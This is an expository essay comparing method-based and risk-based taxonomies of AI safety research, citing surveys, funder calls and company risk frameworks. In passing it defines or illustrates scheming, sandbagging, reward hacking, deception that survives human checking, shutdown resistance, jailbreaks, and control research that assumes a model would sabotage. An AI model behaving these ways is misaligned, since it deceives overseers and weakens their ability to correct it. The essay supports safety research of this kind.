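# Sorting AI safety research by method or by risk, and what each leaves out

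## What a taxonomy of AI safety research does and how it can hide a problem

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Machine learning engineers, mathematicians, security specialists and social scientists all contribute, and they do not always read each other's work. Anyone who wants an overview needs a taxonomy, which is a list of headings for sorting the research, with rules for what goes under each.

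The two main kinds of taxonomy sort research by method and by risk. The headings of a method-based taxonomy name techniques or research areas. A clear example is *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt (2025)*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. It has headings such as "value learning & specification", and the researcher tells readers that the categories follow research areas, not threat models. The headings of a risk-based taxonomy name sources or kinds of harm. The risk chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has three: malicious use (such as cyberattacks), malfunctions (such as loss of control) and systemic risks (such as effects on the labour market).

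A few terms appear in nearly every such list. Interpretability is the attempt to work out from a model's internals what it computes and why. Robustness research is about keeping a model's behaviour sound when its inputs differ from its training data or have been crafted by an attacker. Scalable oversight covers ways of supervising a model when people cannot practically check its outputs themselves, for instance by having models debate each other. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do.

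Unlike those terms, which name kinds of work, the rest name dangers. Misalignment means the AI system itself acts against its developer's intent. Misuse means a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Structural risk is harm that arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and that fixing any one of them would not have prevented. For example, two companies might each cut their testing short because the other is about to release, and reforming one of them would not end the race.

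### Who uses the lists

Newcomers use taxonomies to choose work. The stated aims of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), one edition of an annual survey, include helping new researchers learn their options and showing funders what already has money. For the 2025 edition, Arb Research, the group that ran the project, sorted about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas, which are bodies of work held together by similar methods, aims or people. A list of agendas works fairly well for newcomers, who mostly want to know what they could start on with the skills they have.

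Funders use taxonomies to write calls for proposals, so the headings affect which research gets funded. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research across 21 areas in five clusters. It expected to fund some work outside those areas but promised priority to applications inside them. It also acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators already knew and was not meant as a ranking of what matters most.

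Companies need a list for a different purpose, which is to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, and that decision starts from dangers. Google DeepMind, for example, names four risk areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that regulations and companies' own commitments already require risk assessments, and that these can determine whether a system costing billions of dollars is released.

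Then there are surveyors, who count papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a comparison of two bodies of literature, found safety papers clustering on adversarial attacks, robustness and reinforcement learning, while ethics papers clustered on bias, fairness and harm to people. What a surveyor finds depends on the boxes. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), reliability has a class of its own, so a paper on robustness that older safety agendas would have claimed may add nothing to the safety total. (What counts as safety is a dispute in its own right.)

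### One project, sorted twice

In an invented example, a small team wants an alarm that goes off when a chatbot gives a deceptive answer. The team collects a few thousand transcripts, some honest and some deceptive, runs them through the model and records the activations, which are the long lists of numbers the model computes at each layer to produce its next word. The team then trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input.

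The simplest design is a linear probe, and *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, gives the recipe. Write $h(x)$ for the activations at one layer on transcript $x$. The probe computes a score

$$s(x) = \frac{w^{\top}h(x)}{\kappa} + b$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed scale. Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, while the language model stays frozen. The penalty on each transcript is $\log(1 + e^{-y\,s(x)})$, with $y = +1$ for a falsehood and $y = -1$ otherwise. A confident wrong verdict therefore costs a lot and a confident right one almost nothing, which pushes the score above zero on falsehoods and below zero on the rest.

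A method-based taxonomy puts the project under interpretability. Open Philanthropy had an area for this work called "activation monitoring", in its cluster on model transparency. Arb Research has a heading for lie and deception detectors within "white-box safety", meaning work that looks inside the model. A reader learns from such a label what the daily work involves. The team needs access to the model's activations, so an outside auditor who can only send prompts could not repeat the work. The reader also knows where to look for comparable results. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and Socha, 2025), for example, reports that its linear probes did no better than chance on models of 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on models above 7 billion, and passed 90 percent on the versions tuned for reasoning.

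A reader who sees only the label "interpretability" cannot tell which danger the research addresses. The same kind of probe can detect deceptive intent in a model or flag users who want help with a weapon, depending on the transcripts it is trained on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on monitors for Google's models, cites both earlier probes that detect deceptive intent and proposals for misuse classifiers that need little compute because they reuse a model's internal features.

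A risk-based taxonomy puts the project under misalignment. This makes its purpose clear, and a company's policy staff can list the probe as one mitigation (any measure that lowers the chance or the size of a harm) against that danger. But the heading doesn't show how the probe works. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, would go under the same heading, though it fails for different reasons. The written reasoning may not reflect what the model actually computed, whereas a probe may have learned some quirk of its training transcripts. If both are listed only as "misalignment", readers can't tell whether they would fail together.

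Choosing the risk label also requires a judgement that the probe does not supply. It is misuse if the chatbot lies because a fraudster's prompt instructed it to, and misalignment if it lies to its developer about its own behaviour, but the alarm might well go off in both cases. Arb Research notes a related split among researchers, some of whom define deception by intent, while others ask only whether the model states something it believes to be false.

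### Other ways to divide the field

Research can also be sorted by principles other than method and risk. Casper and colleagues sort mainly by stage in a system's life: risk assessment, development, control after deployment, and societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts problems by stage of the risk management process, from planning to mitigation, and then by why each remains open, for example because scientists have not reached a consensus or because current practice clashes with established risk management.

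A list can also sort research by the level of system it studies: one model, a person with a model, an organisation, or a society. The deception probe belongs at the level of one model. A study of whether staff come to trust that probe too much belongs one level up. A list sorted by method would probably put that study in a different category from the probe, or leave it out.

Policymakers tend to ask for research sorted by field of harm. In a note for them, Casper and colleagues take the priorities they had arranged by stage and regroup them under cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and a few other fields.

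### Four ways to hide a problem

The same is true of classification in other fields. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of classification in medicine, nursing and apartheid South Africa, describes a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. Ideally, the system follows one consistent principle, its boxes do not overlap, and it covers everything. Bowker and Star found no working system that met all three conditions and doubted that any could.

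Lists of AI safety problems mix different kinds of items. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the technical agenda to an earlier paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and its five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift. Reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, is a failure, while scalable oversight is a remedy. The list was useful even though it presents the two as the same sort of thing.

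Bowker and Star are more concerned with how categories make some things visible and hide others. "Each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another," they write, and they consider this inescapable and not bad in itself. In their nursing example, much of what nurses do, such as calming and educating patients, had no place in the medical record, and hospitals included its cost in the price of the room. Researchers at the University of Iowa then drew up a classification of 336 nursing interventions, partly to make that work visible. But administrators can also monitor, and perhaps cut, the work that the classification records.

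A taxonomy hides a problem if its readers would not learn of the problem or would not see it as a single problem. The most obvious cause is a missing heading. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gave societal resilience no main heading and placed it within the area called control. A year later, Casper and colleagues gave it a main heading because growing misuse and malfunction incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Research on resilience already existed, but now someone skimming the contents page would find it.

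Some taxonomies include a problem only under a leftover heading, such as "other", that collects whatever the main headings do not fit. Arb Research puts tests of whether models resist being shut down under "Other evals", with tests of honesty and of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Few people who worry about shutdown would think to look there. Open Philanthropy had a leftover cluster, "Alternative approaches to mitigating AI risks", for areas outside the scope of the rest. It held two topics, including conceptual work on what the risks from powerful AI are, and applicants in either faced a "high bar". Bowker and Star describe a rule of thumb from the international classification of diseases that seems relevant here. Its designers used "not elsewhere classified" throughout the lower levels but never at the top, to keep the uncertainty local. Arb Research's leftover headings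 follow that rule, but Open Philanthropy's did not because it was a top-level cluster.

A taxonomy can also hide a problem by splitting it across several headings. Arb Research lists 11 outputs under lie and deception detectors, 13 under deception evaluations, 7 under evaluations for scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims while faking compliance) and 9 under sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on a test). These add up to 40, though some outputs may be counted twice because Arb Research lets an item appear in several places. That is close to the 44 under sparse coding, an interpretability technique and the second-largest heading in the review, but a reader going down the list sees four modest topics instead of one large one. The Singapore document splits up cyber misuse in a similar way. The note for policymakers gathers the priorities into one paragraph, but they come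 from five subsections across three of the four stages.

Finally, the makers of a list can name a problem and declare it out of scope. Arb Research does this with misuse, policy, resilience and AI rights, among others, and Casper and colleagues do it with AI policy research. This is the most honest way to leave something out, and it is understandable when there are 70 agendas to cover. A careful reader will learn from the introduction that the problem exists, but people copy the headings into slides and spreadsheets, where the exclusions no longer appear.

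### Hidden and neglected

A neglected problem is one that researchers spend little time on, whether or not the taxonomy names it. Loose complaints about taxonomies often confuse this with a problem being hidden, which depends on how the taxonomy lists problems.

A problem can get a lot of research without having its own category in a taxonomy, or have a clear name and get little. Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) splits up deception, though there are plainly many papers on it. The review treats misuse as out of scope, yet Google's researchers build monitors against it. The review's website matches agendas to a set of core alignment problems. It lists 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown.

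Even that comparison is less reliable than it looks, because agendas differ greatly in size. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", the routine work of adjusting a model by optimising its outputs, while other agendas have only two papers. The survey also draws only on public information, and Arb Research acknowledges that it mostly covers problems that someone can already write a paper about. A low count may mean that few people work on a problem, or that the people who do have nothing publishable yet.

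Problems that are both hidden by a taxonomy and neglected are the hardest to find. Counting the entries under each heading is the obvious way to look for neglect, but it cannot reveal a problem that has no heading. Someone who suspects that a taxonomy causes neglect has to measure the work independently of it, for instance by searching the literature for the problem itself, and then rule out more ordinary explanations. The most likely one is that the problem lacks a ready method, meaning a known technique that lets a researcher start on it and show a result within months. A problem without such a method might attract too few researchers under any set of headings.

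## The case for sorting by method, and what it leaves out

An engineer who has trained image classifiers and wants to work on AI safety can read a list of methods and find the two or three where her experience would be useful next month. A list of dangers helps her much less, since work on "misalignment" could mean writing proofs or reading chatbot transcripts. A method's skills and tools also tend to carry over from one danger to another. Arb Research describes this in *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in its annual review. Researchers who know how to probe and steer a model's internals can use the same tools to look for hidden goals or for emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general.

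Researchers can also compare progress within a method. In research on robustness to attackers, the standard set-up lets the attacker add a disturbance $\delta$ to an image as long as

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small budget and $p$ fixes how to measure size. (With $p = \infty$, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$.) Two teams that have never met can report accuracy at the same $\varepsilon$, and everyone can see whose defence held up better. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that good datasets and benchmarks make a research goal tractable and draw large communities to it. It is hard to imagine an equally clean score for "loss of control".

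A well-defined score can stop reflecting the real danger, though. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) accept that simplified problems drive progress but warn against focusing too heavily on any one of them. Someone who writes malware, for example, only needs the detector to miss it and has no reason to keep it nearly identical to harmless software. A defence that does well when changes are limited to a small $\varepsilon$ may therefore do little against the attacks people will face.

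One method can help with several dangers. An anomaly detector flags inputs or behaviour unlike those a system has encountered before. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use it to catch models that game their objectives, spot suspicious network activity and trigger fail-safes. A forum post that Hendrycks later co-wrote adds detecting models with hidden backdoors, malicious users and even new pathogens in hospitals. A risk-based taxonomy would have to list the detector under four or five headings, or choose one and mislead readers about its other uses.

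Hendrycks and Mazeika give this a more general form, which they borrow from hazard analysis:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

The multiplication sign only means that the terms interact. A chemical plant can reduce risk by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from town (exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). In AI, on this account, alignment research lowers the hazard from the model itself, monitoring lowers exposure and robustness lowers vulnerability. Each kind of work can therefore reduce many different risks.

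They also object to requiring all safety research to show a direct link to a particular failure. Accidents in complex systems have many contributing causes, such as operators who have learned to ignore alarms or deadlines that leave too little time for testing. A tool that makes inspection cheaper lowers the risk of an accident without fixing any specific failure identified in advance. This is probably the strongest argument for sorting by method, because it is about more than convenience. Sorting by risk encourages researchers to tell a neat story linking their project to one catastrophe, even though some useful work can't be linked to a single catastrophe.

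Finally, researchers who share a method need not agree on which danger is real. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", referring to scenarios involving superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy and someone who worries about it can both study why a model fails on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks has acknowledged that he and his colleagues wrote the 2021 paper for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. But if headings attract a broad audience because they don't mention the danger, a newcomer can't work out from them what the danger is.

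### The 2016 and 2021 lists

According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, AI safety began with philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were concerned with existential risk, and *Concrete Problems* turned their worries into a technical agenda. In that paper, Amodei and colleagues considered only accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They picked problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and proposed experiments, such as training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that it can also estimate how likely it is to be wrong about noisy or accented speech.

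"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups its five problems by where in the design process things go wrong, and explains them with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the designer writes down the wrong objective, the robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). If the designer knows what she wants but can't check often enough, the robot has to guess whether a stray phone is rubbish (the problem of scalable oversight). Even if the objective is fine, the learning may go wrong, and the robot might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (a failure of safe exploration) or bring harsh factory chemicals into an office (distributional shift).

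So the paper grouped problems by cause. It is an ancestor of today's method-based taxonomies because its criteria for including problems favoured those that people could start experimenting on.

The discussion of side effects shows how such a problem becomes a search for a technique. The obvious fix is to penalise change. If $s_0$ is the state of the room at the start and $s_i$ its state now, the designer subtracts from the robot's reward a penalty that grows with the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$. But the robot would then resist every change, including those other people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had followed a passive policy, $\pi_{null}$, and done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause harm, for example if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also consider penalising the robot's influence, using a measure called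 empowerment, which captures how precisely an agent's actions control its future surroundings. As written, this measure would score control of a button that cuts power to a million homes as a single bit. None of these ideas works yet, but each has a specific flaw that a graduate student could start working on straight away.

The paper ends with a list of related topics it leaves aside: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Some of these have since become central to the field. *Mind the Gap!* even counts interpretability among the interventions that emerged from the 2016 agenda, which seems generous given that transparency was outside the five problems. Abuse, which most people now call misuse, has been less readily accepted as part of the field.

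Five years later, two of the 2016 authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, joined Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini to write *Unsolved Problems*. It has four headings: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (steering models), and systemic safety (hazards in the setting where people use the models). It also adds problems that recent progress had exposed, such as unplanned abilities like the arithmetic GPT-3 picked up as it grew larger. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the 2021 list as broader than the 2016 one because it includes monitoring and systemic effects.

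The 2021 headings are as mixed as the 2016 ones:

| List | Heading | What the heading names |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Negative side effects | A failure |
| 2016 | Reward hacking | A failure |
| 2016 | Scalable oversight | A family of methods |
| 2016 | Safe exploration | A goal for the training period |
| 2016 | Robustness to distributional shift | A goal, in a particular setting |
| 2021 | Robustness | A property of the model |
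| 2021 | Monitoring | An activity, with its tools |
| 2021 | Alignment | A goal |
| 2021 | Systemic safety | A setting |

Because of this mixture, the same research can be filed in different places. In the 2021 paper, research on honest models comes under monitoring, because people can supervise a model more easily if it reports what it believes. In the later forum post, Hendrycks puts honest AI under alignment. Both choices are defensible, since honesty helps the supervisor and is also something people want from the model. But a reader who learned the field from one document would look for this research in the wrong place in the other.

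Systemic safety is also narrower than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues include two projects under it, machine learning for cyberdefence and machine learning to help leaders forecast and make decisions. They say that policy and governance will be integral to safe deployment, but they concentrate on empirical machine learning because they expect most of their readers to do such work. In their introduction, they warn more broadly that competition may push companies to take shortcuts, citing Boeing, which kept unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people. None of the four headings is about competition between AI developers. The closest they come is a remark that using machine learning to help people cooperate might one day become a research area.

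### Plaut's 31 topics

The postdoctoral researcher behind *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt (2025)* is Ben Plaut, and his list is a purer case of sorting by method. It has 31 topics in eight groups:

- alignment
- security
- robustness and reliability
- interpretability and transparency
- formal methods and structured reasoning
- evaluation and deployment
- model governance
- socio-technical factors

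Besides threat models, he rules out sorting by stages in a model's life, and he accepts that the headings overlap because research areas do.

He mostly sorts by method. Topics such as formal verification, uncertainty quantification and mechanistic interpretability (working out a model's computation circuit by circuit) describe what researchers do. But "evaluation and deployment" sounds a lot like two life-cycle stages. One topic within alignment, "optimization pressure & failure modes", lists reward hacking and power-seeking, which are things that go wrong, alongside corrigibility, which developers want.

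Misuse has no topic of its own. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions, come under security. Tests for dangerous capabilities come under red-teaming, and output filtering comes under runtime monitoring. Each placement is sensible, but a policymaker who asked what researchers are doing about misuse would need someone to tell her which topics to look under.

The last group contains fairness, user interface design, human-in-the-loop systems and societal impact. Plaut says he is covering technical AI safety rather than all "beneficial AI" research. He treats these topics briefly because people associate them less with "safety", though he adds that they are definitely relevant to it. That reason rests on what people in the field customarily call safety rather than on how much harm could follow. But designing an interface through which people oversee a model is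 technical work by most standards. The four topics seem to share little except that they involve people or society, so the group is close to a catch-all.

Societal impact gets one entry, which covers climate, democracy and the economy together, while formal methods get five. Plaut warns that the amount of detail mostly reflects what he is familiar with, and he says in the comments that his background tilts the list towards academia. But his last group also follows an existing division between AI ethics and AI safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found that studies of labour conditions and the environment feature much more prominently in the ethics literature than in the safety literature.

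One reader turned the taxonomy into a spreadsheet. Some of its columns suit a list of methods well, such as the skills a topic builds, its foundational papers and the academic groups working on it. Another column records whether work on the topic helps reduce catastrophic or existential risk at all, which the reader apparently felt the list didn't show.

### The 70 agendas in the Shallow Review

Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* sorts research more by method than the previous year's review did. The main division used to be between "control" and "understanding", which are aims. It is now between "black-box" work, which treats the model as a sealed unit, and "white-box" work, which looks inside it. Arb Research also says that its agendas are now "less charisma-based", presumably meaning less tied to well-known researchers, and more about the type of solution.

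The black-box half includes routine training methods, filtering of training data, and control, which tries to get useful work out of a model while assuming it would sabotage you if it could. The white-box half is interpretability. Separate sections cover work outside this split, namely safety by construction (designs meant to come with guarantees), getting AI systems to do the alignment work, theory, situations with many agents, and evaluations, which had grown too large to fit anywhere else. Another section is organized by company.

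The border between the black-box and white-box halves is not very firm. "Inference-time: Steering" involves manipulating a model's internal representations but is in the black-box half, while "Activation engineering", which involves modifying internal activations to steer outputs, is in the white-box half. Arb Research concedes that its white-box section "isn't very conceptually clean". It also tried having an AI system rebuild the taxonomy from the papers up, and separately tried automated clustering, but was unhappy with both results. The tools may have been at fault, or the papers may not fall into tidy groups.

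The stated scope is technical work meant to prevent future systems from having large *unintended* negative effects. The word "unintended" rules out misuse, and "technical" rules out policy. Arb Research also leaves out strategy, open-source intelligence, indirect risk, general tests of capability, and work closer to products or "technical policy", such as standards, legislation, secure data centres and automated cybersecurity. Yet it still includes work on misuse: six outputs on whether models have dangerous knowledge about biological and chemical weapons, an agenda on stopping malicious people from removing the safeguards from models with public weights, and another on making models forget subjects like virology or hacking. Methods are worth listing because they can address several dangers, but this also makes it hard to exclude any one danger.

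Arb Research tried to include work that is early or hard to describe, "but in general we fail and mostly capture legible work on legible problems". Part of this bias towards publishable problems comes from where the team looked. They collected papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, papers by about 120 known researchers, and posts on two forums. They spent about two hours on each entry and made some mistakes. For example, a reader pointed out that the three titles under "Neglected Approaches" matched no real papers, although the links led to real work.

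The rest of the problem comes from using agendas as the unit of classification, because an agenda exists only once somebody is working on it. Arb Research moves agendas with no public output that year to the bottom of the page and inactive ones to a section called "Graveyard", but a problem that nobody has started on isn't listed at all.

### Problems that no technique addresses

A method-based taxonomy can include a problem that has no technique yet. *Unsolved Problems* included "value clarification", which means building systems that can reason about ethics well enough to correct mistaken goals. In the later post, Hendrycks wrote that researchers were doing "Nothing" about it, but he still rated the topic as highly important. The 2021 paper could include it because it had a first step to propose, which was to build a system that scores well in the philosophy olympiad.

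The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also includes some very abstract work. It lists ten outputs in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what an agent is, and four on how an aligned system could modify itself without becoming misaligned. Researchers in these areas are a long way from a working safeguard.

What a method-based taxonomy can't easily hold is a problem that nobody knows how to state as a task. Hendrycks says so himself: "There are additional problems in alignment, but many have yet to be concretized." He moves on without saying in that passage which problems he means. A newcomer therefore learns that something is missing but not what it is, and this is probably the hardest kind of omission to repair, since the people best placed to write the missing entries are the ones who don't yet know what to put in them. (Whether such problems also attract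 few researchers is a separate matter.)

### Whether the techniques are enough together

Even if every technique on a list works fairly well, a company that wants to release a model still needs to know whether together they are enough against a given danger. Hendrycks and colleagues approach this question by comparing areas of research to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only if the holes line up.

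How much protection the stack gives depends on whether they do line up. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability $p$, it has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1 - p)$$

nines, so 90 percent is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. Take three invented safeguards that each stop 90 percent of attacks. If they fail independently, all three fail together on $0.1^3$ of attacks, or one in a thousand, which is three nines. If all three miss the same tenth of attacks, the company has paid for three safeguards and still has one nine. A list of methods would look identical in both cases.

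*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reviews a sample of alignment techniques and analyses, in theory, which ways of failing they share. The paper calls this analysis exploratory and asks readers to treat its conclusions with care, so it doesn't establish how correlated the failures really are. It recommends that researchers report whether a technique shares weaknesses with others, and that they give priority to techniques likely to fail at different times from the leading ones. Someone choosing a project from a list of methods can't see which techniques share weaknesses. Fifty more papers on a popular technique would make the research on that list look stronger, but they may add less protection than five on an unfashionable technique with different weaknesses.

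One reason to expect different safety methods to fail together is that they rely on the same assumptions. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* presents the case for iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of models, as a series of assumptions, including that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice and that training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour. If the assumption about deception is wrong, a model could plausibly fool the people who rate its answers during training and also pass a later test that looks only at its answers. A method-based taxonomy would list the training and the test separately, even though both would have failed for the same reason.

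Method-based taxonomies partly address whether safeguards are enough. Plaut includes a topic for safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is fit to deploy. Anyone writing one has to ask whether the safeguards are enough. But safety cases are listed as one of 31 topics, alongside benchmarking and red-teaming, even though they concern how the other topics combine. To fix this, someone has to choose a danger and go through the methods with that danger in mind, because adding more methods to the list wouldn't show how they combine.

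### Work outside machine learning

The case against method-based taxonomies is strongest for problems whose solutions may not involve machine learning. Plaut's "model governance" group omits laws and institutions, despite its name. Its three topics are managing datasets, fine-tuning models safely, and watermarking, all of which engineers do to a model or its data. The omission matters most for structural risk. For example, a treaty or a shared testing schedule might slow down two companies that are racing each other to release models, but a better probe won't.

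A researcher who works on collective intelligence described being in this position in a comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. The commenter said this work is "not really" technical AI safety, although it is aimed directly at two of the problems the review uses as reference points. One is that somebody else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first. The commenter also thought that human coordination becomes more important if alignment turns out to be hard. If so, a list of technical methods is least complete in the situation that worries safety researchers most.

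Academic publishing reinforces the gap. According to *Whose Safety?*, machine learning conferences rarely publish papers on governance, participation or accountability, so anyone who builds a list from those conferences will find few of them. The gap isn't total, since Plaut has a topic on multi-agent alignment that includes mechanism design, the study of rules that make it in people's interest to behave well. Arb Research also lists 13 outputs under "Aligning what?", which covers AI-assisted institutions and economic systems as well as single models. Still, these topics tend to cover the parts of a social problem that an AI researcher can model, and leave out negotiation and law-making.

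### The defenders' reply

Defenders of method-based taxonomies answer these criticisms by saying that a list of techniques was never meant to be a list of dangers. Plaut does describe his headings as research areas, and he asks for corrections. Hendrycks writes that his post is "not intended to be a list of all problems in AI safety", only of those that suit empirical machine learning and that researchers can pursue without making models more capable in general. It would be unfair to criticise such lists for not covering every danger.

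The reply works well for Plaut's taxonomy but less well for *Unsolved Problems*. Hendrycks and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive, but they also write that work on all four problems helps to create "comprehensive and layered protective measures against a wide range of safety threats". That is a claim about dangers, and a list of research areas can't support it. A newcomer will also reasonably expect from the title that the list is complete.

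The reply also leaves out how other people use the lists. In its guide to research areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) starred its favourite topics and encouraged applicants considering several areas to choose a starred one if they could. A funder is entitled to have favourites, but an applicant choosing among 21 areas is also, in effect, choosing which dangers to work on, and may assume that a danger missing from the list matters less. Disclaimers in the introduction won't prevent that unless someone also keeps a list of the dangers and checks the methods against it.

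## The case for sorting by risk, and what it leaves out

A list of dangers can be used to check a list of methods only if it contains the right dangers. In 2019, people usually divided the dangers into accidents (such as a self-driving car misreading the road) and misuse (such as a faked video meant to cause political disruption). In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) accepted that this division had been useful but argued that it missed a great deal.

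Their complaint was that both headings pick out the last step in a chain of causes, which is either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policymakers who look only at that step will think of ethical guidelines, bans on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for the culprit. Earlier steps may matter more. On one prominent account of the First World War, Europe's railways helped to bring it about, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. (Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.)

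Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation people are in and how that situation affects the technology. If a would-be attacker loses his motive or a careless engineer becomes patient, the chance of misuse or an accident may fall a lot, but changing one person leaves a structural risk about where it was. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

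Once they had named the gap, they could call for social scientists and historians to help fill it, since many people in those fields study how wars or segregation come about without anyone necessarily intending them. They also wanted more work on norms and institutions that several companies or countries would adopt together. An engineer adding techniques to a method-based taxonomy would probably not have thought to include historians.

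### Why start from harm

The basic argument for sorting by risk is that safety research exists to prevent harm. Someone who starts from a danger has to ask what would stop it, and the answer may be an existing technique, a new one, or something outside machine learning.

A list of dangers also shows which ones have no safeguards ready. One good example is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. For each danger it tracks, OpenAI gives the levels of capability at which the danger becomes serious, called High and Critical, along with the harm that could follow and the safeguards it will require. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, and one way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. For High, OpenAI lists security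 controls and safeguards against misuse. For Critical, it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The table shows that OpenAI had not yet specified them. A method-based taxonomy would not show this gap, because it has no rows for risks.

Policymakers can act on a list like this because they can attach a duty to a danger. A law requiring companies to assess whether a model helps people build weapons leaves them free to change their methods, while one requiring interpretability might be out of date in two years. The level of danger can also trigger a decision, whereas a list of 31 research topics gives a company no threshold for acting. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was its first to meet the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards as a result.

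Risk headings also give a company the specific danger it needs to judge whether its safeguards are enough together. Under Google DeepMind's plan for misuse, staff first describe realistic ways someone could cause severe harm with a model, then test whether the model has the necessary capabilities. If it does, they add safeguards, and a separate team tries to break through them. That team gets extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in much more effort. The results go into a safety case. The method is still rough, since researchers can measure how hard it is to get at a dangerous capability but can't yet say much about how that relates to the overall risk.

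### Google DeepMind's four areas

That plan comes from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and they have in mind systems that match or beat the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They limit themselves to severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity, and they describe four areas of risk:

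| Area | Definition | Example | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intentionally tells the system to do harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | A system gives answers that survive human checking, though it knows they are wrong | The AI is an adversary |
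| Mistakes | A short run of outputs directly causes harm, and the system did not know that it would | An agent running a power grid burns out a line that it didn't know needed maintenance | The world is complex |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it | People gradually lose their influence to AI systems without any one system seizing it | Incentives and culture |

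The word "knowingly" separates misalignment, which takes up much of the paper, from mistakes, which Shah and colleagues set aside. They use the word much more broadly than most people would. A model counts as knowing even if it has merely learned an "instinctive" bias, or if training has taught it to "honestly believe" that its developer is wrong and some harmful action is good. Misalignment therefore includes deception and scheming, but also much behaviour that involves neither.

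This makes misalignment hard to distinguish from mistakes. If the agent on the power grid overloads the line because nobody told it about the maintenance, that is a mistake. But if training rewarded it for delivering as much power as possible, and it picked up a habit of discounting maintenance warnings, the overload looks more like misalignment on the broad reading of "knowing". The damage to the line would be the same in both cases, so an engineer would have to find out what the model had represented internally to classify the incident, which researchers can only partly do.

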